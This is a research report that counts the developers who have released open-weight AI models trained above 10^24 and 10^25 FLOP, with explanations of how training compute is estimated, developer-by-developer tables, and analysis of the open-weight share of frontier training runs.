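# Open-weight model developers training above 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP

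## How open weights, developers and training compute are counted

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has put its trained parameters online for anyone to download. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Most of the best-known chatbots are not open-weight, and people use them through a company's servers without getting a copy. Researchers and lawmakers often sort both kinds of model by training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Two common thresholds are 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. This report counts and names the organizations that have released the weights of models above each threshold.

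As of December 2026, many developers have trained open-weight models above 10^24 FLOP, and only a few have done so above 10^25. By February 2026, Tramel's table of flagship open-weight models had enough detail to place ten developers above 10^24. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the only model in the table that exceeds 10^25 on published figures. Other candidates are missing from the table or lack a published figure. The count above 10^25 is also more sensitive to changes of definition and modest errors, because several models are within a factor of two of that threshold.

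### What counts as open

In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are open-weight. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source. Claude and GPT are neither, since their makers sell access through an API, which passes requests to the company's own machines.

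*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also requires that users be free to modify and fine-tune the parameters. Licence restrictions complicate this condition. Mistral published Mistral Large 2 in 2024 for research and non-commercial use only. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 in July 2026 on the condition that businesses selling access to hosted models get a separate agreement before any commercial use if their revenue exceeds 20 million dollars in twelve months. The headline of Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* uses "open-source", but Willison (2026) noticed that Moonshot's own materials consistently use "open weight".

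Whether people can download a model's weights is a better test for counting it as open-weight than its licence is. A developer can't recall weights once others have copied them, and a licence restrains only people who intend to obey it. Research-only releases therefore count, but models offered only through an API don't, whatever the price or usage limits.

### Who counts as a developer

A developer here is an organization that trains a base model, starting from random parameters and paying for pre-training, the long first stage that normally takes most of the compute. Far more organizations start from somebody else's weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, a coding startup, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. If Cursor were credited with Kimi's training compute, every hobbyist who adjusts a downloaded model would be too, and the count would no longer measure who can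 carry out a large training run.

Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, follows the same rule. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP has one entry for Llama 3.1 405B and none for the variants and fine-tunes that others built on it. Its projections of future model numbers also cover only models that involved a new training run. Thinking Machines is a less clear case. According to Fortune, the company used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. This used Kimi K2.5's output, not its weights, so any base training the company did itself still counts.

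There can be far more models than developers in a count. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had 33 open and closed models from only 12 developers, including eight models from OpenAI. By Tramel's figures, four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 from a single release pass 10^24 FLOP, but they add only one developer to the count.

### The arithmetic

The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads as one unit.

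The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, adding 4, because every layer needs two sets of products, one for the error signal passed to the previous layer and one for the correction to its own parameters. The rule leaves out attention, the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, so its estimates are somewhat low for models trained on very long documents.

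Llama 3.1 405B is the easy case. Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own report gives the same figure as its pre-training budget.

DeepSeek-V3 needs more care. It is a mixture-of-experts model, built from many sub-networks of which only a few run for any given token. The total is 671 billion parameters, but each token uses 37 billion. N has to be that smaller, active number, which is also how *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to open models. With 14.8 trillion tokens:

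6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total parameter count instead would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than for Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek used less than a tenth of Meta's compute. Knowing that a model has a trillion parameters is therefore little help in working out which compute threshold it has crossed.

Even the active parameter count depends on what is included. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six open models (not to be confused with Moonshot's Kimi K2), lists 23.6 billion active "backbone" parameters for the largest. About 3.1 billion more lie outside the backbone, apparently in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Including them raises the compute estimate by up to 13%. That hardly matters for a model estimated at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it could push one at 9.7 × 10^24 over the 10^25 threshold.

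### When training comes in stages

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32.6 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The rule gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for that run. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot made the next model by training a copy of K2, saved near the end of pre-training, on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. That training adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 6.0 × 10^24. The total is a slight overestimate because it includes the part of K2's pre-training after the copy was saved.

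The cumulative figure is the right one for the model because both training stages shaped its parameters. Tramel also counts both stages, listing K2.5 at 30.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot's position is the same under either figure, since both put K2.5 between the two thresholds. But if a different company had downloaded K2 and run the second stage itself, it would have used 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP without training a base model from scratch, which is far too much compute to call a fine-tune. Crediting each organization with the compute it used itself includes such a company and still excludes hobbyists doing small fine-tunes.

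Reinforcement learning compute is harder to count. After pre-training, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating an answer takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training on it takes about 6 more. The headline token totals for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 cover only pre-training, so they exclude reinforcement learning.

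Leaving out post-training compute may put DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pre-training tokens, which imply 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the threshold. After pre-training, DeepSeek built separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, trained each with reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The released model depends on these specialists, although nobody downloads them. An unofficial web summary, *DeepSeek V4*, puts post-training for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. A similar share would bring V4-Pro to roughly 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, so its total quite possibly exceeds the threshold. The same problem arises on a larger scale with Kimi K3, for which *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* counts nine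 teacher models that Moonshot trained and then distilled into one.

Synthetic data is text that another model has written or rewritten. Its tokens count toward D when a model trains on them, but the training-run figure leaves out the compute used to generate them. That compute is often small relative to the run. NVIDIA used a Qwen model with about 3 billion active parameters to rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens for Nemotron-3 Nano. The rephrasing took around 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a few percent of the training run. The share can be much higher when a larger model generates the text. Arcee, an American company, trained Trinity Large with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP on data that included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If a model with 32 billion active parameters had generated them, that would have taken about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, equal to nearly 40% of the compute used for training.

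### When the inputs are missing

If a developer publishes parameter and token counts, the 6ND rule is the best method available. Otherwise, one can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, describes a plan for about 70 days of training on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic (about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip), that would be 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Real runs fall well short of full speed. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) assumed 30 to 50% when estimating training costs, which would put A.X K2 between 2.1 and 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high, would double both figures.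 Either way, the estimate falls between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but the method is too rough to be much more precise than that.

Training compute can be estimated from cost instead of chip counts. Epoch AI divided a known training cost by a cloud provider's prices to get its estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the first Mistral Large.

As a last resort, Epoch AI imputes a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve between compute and score using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI does not apply this method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also reflect the extra compute they use while answering.

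To see how far off this can be, Epoch AI hid each known model in turn and estimated it from the rest. The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Some of the results:

| Model held out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
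| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The error puts Qwen2.5-72B on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP. An error of that size can change how a model near the threshold is classified, but not one near 10^26. Epoch AI acknowledged this uncertainty. Alongside the 33 models it counted as above 10^25, it listed 22 others that it believed were below but could not confidently rule out.

Imputing training compute from benchmark scores goes wrong because other things also raise scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) regresses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, against training compute, controlling for developer and period. Among major developers, the slope is 0.47 for models with above-median compute and 1.10 for the rest. On a flatter curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in inferred compute, so the method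 is least reliable for the bigger models. Efficiency gains add to the error. DeepSeek found that the base model of its later V4.1-Flash roughly matched that of V4-Pro, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 8 or 16 billion active parameters for it, against 49 billion for V4-Pro. For the same number of tokens, it would need between a sixth and a third of the compute, and a curve fitted to older models would miss that difference.

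### Which developers still publish the inputs

Most open-weight developers still publish what the 6ND rule needs. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 releases they classed as open-weight, 23 disclosed the size of the training data. The four that did not were Google's Gemma 3 and all three Mistral entries. Gemma 3 seems to have missed on a technicality. Google stated 14 trillion tokens for the largest version, but the criterion requires a breakdown by type of data, and the model handles images as well as text. Mistral therefore appears to be the only open-weight developer in the sample that gave no figure.

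None of the 27 models met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run. The criterion is strict, requiring a developer to explain how it measured the figure and to cover every stage. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 did not qualify because Meta did not explain how it measured it. Estimating compute from hardware is also becoming harder. Developers disclosed the type and number of chips for nine of the 27 models, the newest being Gemma 3, from March 2025. DeepSeek met that criterion with V3 but has not met it since.

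Islam and Zaman's sample makes the field look better documented than it is, because they normally included a model only if its developer had written a technical report. Tramel's table has no such filter, and it lacks token counts for 2024 models from xAI, Mistral, Cohere and AI21. For some of these models, the rule can be used in reverse to calculate how many training tokens would take them past a threshold. Cohere's Command-R+ has 104 billion parameters, all active, and would pass 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens, far fewer than most of its contemporaries used. The calculation is less conclusive at 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, would pass that threshold at 13.6 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 rests partly on imputation. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass it at about 16 trillion, barely more than Moonshot used for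 K2.

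## Developers that have released weights above 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP

By December 2026, at least 26 developers had released the weights of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Six of them had probably released one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP: Meta, NVIDIA, xAI, Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Only Meta and NVIDIA have published parameter and token counts that put a model over 10^25 on pre-training alone, so the count on the strictest evidence is two. It could be as high as ten, because the evidence doesn't rule out Z.ai, Alibaba, Ant Group or Reflection AI.

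Eleven of the 26 developers are Chinese and nine are American. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have two each, and France and Switzerland have one each. The February 2026 table of flagship models shows only ten developers above 10^24 because it omits many of the others, including Tencent, Meituan and OpenAI.

The list below has one model for each developer, not necessarily its largest. A dash marks an input that the estimate does without.

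| Developer | Country | Model | Weights released | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | Basis of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | US | Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published inputs |
| xAI | US | Grok-2 | Aug 2025 | — | — | 3.0 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 123 | — | 2.1 × 10^25 | Cluster details and benchmarks |
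| NVIDIA | US | Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | 340 | 9 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Published inputs |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 104.2 | — | 1–3 × 10^25 | Inferred from earlier models |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Published inputs, pre-training only |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 72.7 | 18 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
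| Swiss AI Initiative | Switzerland | Apertus 70B | Sep 2025 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Ant Group | China | Ling-1T | Oct 2025 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Huawei | China | openPangu-Ultra-MoE | 2025 | 39 | 19 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| MBZUAI | UAE | K2-Horizon 32B | Nov 2026 | 32.2 | 22 | 4.3 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Falcon 180B | Sep 2023 | 180 | 3.5 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
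| Reflection AI | US | Beam | Nov 2026 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published inputs, pre-training only |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-01 | Jan 2025 | 45.9 | 12 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Meituan | China | LongCat-Flash | Sep 2025 | 27 | 20 | 3.2 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| LG | South Korea | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Jul 2025 | 32 | 14 | 2.7 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Databricks | US | DBRX | Mar 2024 | 36 | 12 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
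| ByteDance | China | Seed-OSS-36B | Aug 2025 | 36 | 12 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2-Flash | Dec 2025 | 15 | 27 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Google | US | Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 27 | 14 | 2.3 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan-Large | Nov 2024 | 52 | 7 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | A.X K1 | Jan 2026 | 33 | 10 | 2.0 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
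| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 5.1 | — | 1.6–3.7 × 10^24 | Published chip-hours |
| Arcee | US | Trinity Large | Jan 2026 | 13 | 17 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Published inputs |
| Ai2 | US | OLMo 3 32B | Nov 2025 | 32 | 6 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Published inputs |

Where a developer has published both inputs, the main error comes from leaving out later training stages, which makes the figure somewhat low. The other estimates are much less certain. In its database, Epoch AI labels a compute figure "Confident" if it is accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore fall below 10^25 even if the estimate is labeled "Confident".

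### The open models in Epoch AI's list of 33

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP is a good starting point because it is unlikely to be missing an open-weight model of that size. Epoch AI reviewed the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware, including Meta, NVIDIA and xAI. It also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to exceed the threshold, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights.

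Three of the 33 models were open-weight when the list came out: Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2. Grok-2 became the fourth in August 2025, when xAI put its weights on Hugging Face.

Nemotron-4 340B, like Llama, is clearly above 10^25 FLOP. NVIDIA trained this dense 340-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure. NVIDIA's later open models are mixture-of-experts designs with far fewer active parameters, so this 2024 model is the basis for placing NVIDIA above 10^25.

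Of the four models, Mistral Large 2 has the weakest case for exceeding 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 implies about 28 trillion training tokens, which would have been a lot for mid-2024. Meta had used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1, and Alibaba was about to use 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. With either of those amounts, Mistral Large 2 would come to between 1.2 and 1.3 × 10^25, so it is probably above the threshold, but by much less than Epoch AI's estimate suggests. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 under a permissive licence, doesn't strengthen the case that Mistral has passed the threshold, because with about 41 billion active parameters it would need 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

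Epoch AI estimated that Grok-2 was trained with 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. It classed the estimate as high-precision. Grok-2 would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if the estimate were more than three times the true figure.

When xAI released the weights of Grok-2, Musk said that those of Grok-3 would follow in about six months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, so it would be the first open-weight model above 10^26. Its release wouldn't change the number of developers above 10^24 or 10^25, because xAI is already counted in both groups.

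Several other entries on the list look as though they should count, but don't:

- Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would be the largest open-weight model on the list. Meta previewed it in April 2025 while it was still in training and has not published the weights.
- Mistral sold access to the first Mistral Large (1.1 × 10^25) through an API and kept the weights private.
- Huawei described Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25) in a technical paper and offered it to commercial customers. The Pangu model whose weights it did publish is a different one, with 39 billion active parameters and less than half the compute.
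- GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25) and GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25) come from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. It has released many open-weight models, but not these two.

Z.ai and Huawei had therefore both trained models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, but had released only models below that threshold. More developers can train a model at that scale than have released the weights of one.

### Kimi K3

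Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the most important uncertain case. The company announced the model on 16 July 2026 and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the full weights by 27 July. They appeared on Hugging Face that month. The model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters but not the number of training tokens. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 104.2 billion active parameters, so K3's training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on more than about 16 trillion tokens.

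Moonshot's earlier models give some idea of how many tokens it might have used:

| Assumption about K3's training data | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As much as K2 | 15.5 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| As much as K2 and K2.5 together | 30.5 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| As much per active parameter as K2 | 49.5 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

Only the first row is below 10^25 FLOP, and it is the least likely. Moonshot trained K2 on about 475 tokens per active parameter. To stay under 10^25, it would have had to cut that ratio to about 154 for K3 while other developers were raising theirs. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had ratios of around 700. In an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Somala and Edelman found that the ratio in open-weight language models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

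Moonshot could have trained K3 with less compute than the trend suggests. Good text is limited, and a developer that triples its model's active parameters may not have three times as much training data. Moonshot also reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, so it could have reached a given level of performance with less compute. But scaling efficiency measures performance relative to compute, not the total compute used, and Moonshot's stated strategy suggests a larger run. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that the company argued open developers had advanced reinforcement learning and inference while neglecting the scale of pre-training, and that they needed to catch up.

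If K3 was trained on only 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, later stages, including its nine teacher models, would need to add 3% more compute for it to pass 10^25. K3 would stay below the threshold only if its dataset was unusually small and its post-training used very little compute, so it belongs in the count. Reaching 10^26 would take 160 trillion tokens, more than three times the highest figure in the table above.

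### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and others near 10^25

DeepSeek-V4-Pro came closer to 10^25 FLOP, with pre-training that fell about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short. Reinforcement learning on about 760 billion tokens would make up the difference, assuming 8 FLOP per active parameter per token.

That isn't many for a 2026 model. Reflection AI, an American company, generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks while training its first open-weight model, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If V4-Pro made as many attempts, they would need to average only 7,600 tokens to bring its total training compute to 10^25 FLOP, and a single attempt at a hard coding problem can be much longer. V4-Pro is therefore more likely above 10^25 than below it, although DeepSeek would have to publish its post-training compute to confirm this.

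Reflection's own model, Beam, used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, so the later stages would have to use about twice that for the total to reach 10^25. The reinforcement learning run occupied 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips for four weeks. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic (about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip), that would be 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Beam would pass 10^25 if the chips averaged a little over 10% of this. Reflection reached 21% in pre-training, but chips usually do worse when they generate text one token at a time. Counting tokens makes 10^25 look less likely. For Beam to reach it, 100 million attempts would have to average about 360,000 tokens each. Beam can handle a million tokens at once, so attempts of that length are possible, but 360,000 would be a very high average.

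Z.ai may have crossed 10^25 FLOP with GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, which it released after GLM-5. If it made either model by training GLM-5 further, another 13 trillion tokens would have been enough. Moonshot added more than that to K2 to make K2.5.

Ant Group is in a similar position. For Ling-2.5-1T, released in early 2026, it raised the number of active parameters to 63 billion and the training data from 20 to 29 trillion tokens. If the first 20 trillion tokens came from the run that produced Ling-1T, the total before post-training is about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only slightly less than for V4-Pro, but there is less evidence about how much compute Ant used for post-training.

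Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. With that much data, any model with more than 46 billion active parameters would exceed 10^25 FLOP. The open Qwen3 models all have fewer active parameters than that, and Alibaba offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through an API. Reflection compared Beam with a newer Max model, Qwen 3.8-Max. Alibaba would probably join the developers with open models above 10^25 FLOP if it released the weights of a Max model trained on a similar amount of data.

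### Between 10^24 and 10^25

Most of the developers between the two thresholds have published enough to leave little doubt that they belong there. The model a developer advertises most isn't always the one that took the most compute to train. *K2-Horizon*, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, presents a model with 375 billion parameters as the flagship of its family. That model uses only 23.6 billion parameters for each token, so pre-training and mid-training it on 17 trillion tokens took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family uses all its parameters for every token and took 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

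The training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is harder to estimate because OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips instead of a token count. At 30 to 50% of their peak speed, the chips would have performed 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But the model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so using all this compute for pre-training would have required at least 70 trillion tokens. More likely, the chips ran less efficiently or reinforcement learning took a large share of the time. At the 21% that Reflection achieved, the total would be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total stays above 10^24 as long as the chips averaged more than about 13% of their peak speed.

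Four other developers very probably belong above 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 30. Cohere's Command-R+ and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large would each pass 10^24 FLOP with less than 2 trillion training tokens, and Baidu's largest open ERNIE 4.5 model, with 47 billion active parameters, would need about 3.5 trillion. The fourth developer is Thinking Machines, whose Inkling is one of four open-weight models that *K2-Horizon* compares with its own flagship. The paper describes the flagship as smaller than most of the four in both total and active parameters. If Inkling is larger than the flagship, it would have passed 10^24 FLOP after at most 7 trillion tokens, about half of what that flagship used in pre-training.

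The largest documented models from a few well-known developers fall just short of 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft trained Phi-4 with about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and 01.AI, a Chinese company, used 6.3 × 10^23 for the largest Yi-1.5 model. Either would cross 10^24 by releasing a moderately larger model, so the number of developers above that threshold is likely to keep rising.

The developers that train open models with the most compute don't necessarily have the most used models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Of these five, only DeepSeek is among the six developers that have probably released weights above 10^25 FLOP.

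## How the open-weight share of the largest training runs has changed

Open-weight models make up roughly a tenth of all models above 10^25 FLOP, and that share has shown no clear trend since the end of 2024. Among models close to the largest training run of their time, the open-weight share fell from about one in six in 2024 to zero in 2025, and no known open model has come close to the largest run since.

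The first of these figures is a fixed-line share, the open-weight part of all models above a set amount of compute. The second is a moving-frontier share, which covers only models near the largest run of their time (here, within a factor of ten of it). An invented example shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 5 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
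| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 10, of which 1 open | 40, of which 8 open |
| Fixed-line share | 10% | 20% |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 20, of which 4 open | 15, none open |
| Moving-frontier share | 20% | 0% |

More open models pass 10^25 FLOP by year 3, but the largest run has grown 20-fold and left them all behind.

### The share above a fixed threshold

Open weights are common at lower thresholds. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, of which 38 (47%) were downloadable. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) reported a similar share that June, and most of the downloadable models in its count had used less than 10^24 FLOP. The April figures imply only about five downloadable models above 10^24 FLOP. The largest, Falcon 180B, used well under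 10^25.

For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives totals for the end of 2023 and 2024 from Epoch AI's data, and a forecast for the end of 2026. The mid-2025 total comes from Epoch AI's own list.

| Date | Open models above 10^25 | All models above 10^25 | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| End of 2024 | 3 | 24 | 13% |
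| Mid-2025 | 3 | 33 | 9% |
| August 2025, with Grok-2 | 4 | 33 or more | 12% or less |
| December 2026 | 6 (probable) | 77 (forecast; range 51–119) | 8% (range 5–12%) |

The whole rise in 2024 came from three releases in June and July: Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. The share then slipped because nine more models were added to the total in half a year, and none of them was open-weight.

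The December 2026 figure is much less reliable, because its total is a forecast and its open models include two uncertain cases, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Several others might also exceed 10^25 FLOP, including GLM-5.3, Ling-2.5-1T, Beam, Mistral Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo. If these six did, the share would be 16%. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to an entry for Ergo that lists 55 billion active parameters, so the model would pass 10^25 FLOP after training on about 30 trillion tokens. It would pass 10^24 after about 3 trillion, so Amazon is almost certainly above the lower threshold.

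The open share probably looks higher than it is because Epoch AI can't list closed models that companies have never revealed. It had no compute figure for eight of the 33 models it did list, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Open developers also leave out compute details. Of the four compute criteria that Islam and Zaman checked, Llama 3.1 met two, DeepSeek-V3 met one and Qwen2.5 met none. But most open developers publish parameter and token counts, which closed developers usually withhold.

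### The distance from the largest run

Llama 3.1 405B had one of the largest training runs to date when Meta released it in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it used about as much compute as GPT-4o, and that only Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used more.

| Date | Largest known run (FLOP) | Largest open-weight model (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Falcon 180B, 3.8 × 10^24 | 13 |
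| July 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 |
| February 2025 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 12 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 |

The last ratio is probably too low. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and closed developers have very likely since trained larger models without publishing the compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, or 130 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

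The moving-frontier share fell just as sharply. By Kumar and Manning's median estimate, developers released 31 models in 2024 within a factor of ten of GPT-4o's training compute. At least five of them (16%) were open: Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen2.5-72B. Once Grok-3 came out, a model needed 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to be within a factor of ten. Six models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list met that threshold, but no open model did.

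Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a milder change. It concludes that the training compute of open models hasn't fallen very far behind the frontier, though the gap has grown. How much it has grown depends on the starting point. The gap has grown tenfold since July 2024, but on the known figures it has hardly changed since April 2024. The result also depends heavily on xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Epoch AI suspects are inefficient for their size. Without them, the highest estimate in the mid-2025 list is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, four times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

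Kimi K3 came out three months after Epoch AI's analysis and fits it fairly well. Training K3 took 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, between 3 and 10 times as much compute as K2 took a year earlier. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so Moonshot probably kept pace with the frontier without catching up. Even at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, K3 used only a sixteenth as much compute as Grok 4, which was by then a year old.

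### Why the largest open models fell behind

Many open-weight developers have far less money for compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the two Chinese companies' stock-market filings to estimate how much of their research spending went on the training runs behind released models:

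| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

At the middle of the price and efficiency ranges that Denain and Wu assume, 30 million dollars buys about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To pass 10^25, either Chinese company would have had to spend nearly a year's budget for final runs on a single model, and both released several. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Z.ai's closed GLM-4-Plus, which it imputed from benchmark scores, is also doubtful. On the same assumptions, a run that size would have cost over 90 million dollars, more than three times what Z.ai spent on final runs in the period above.

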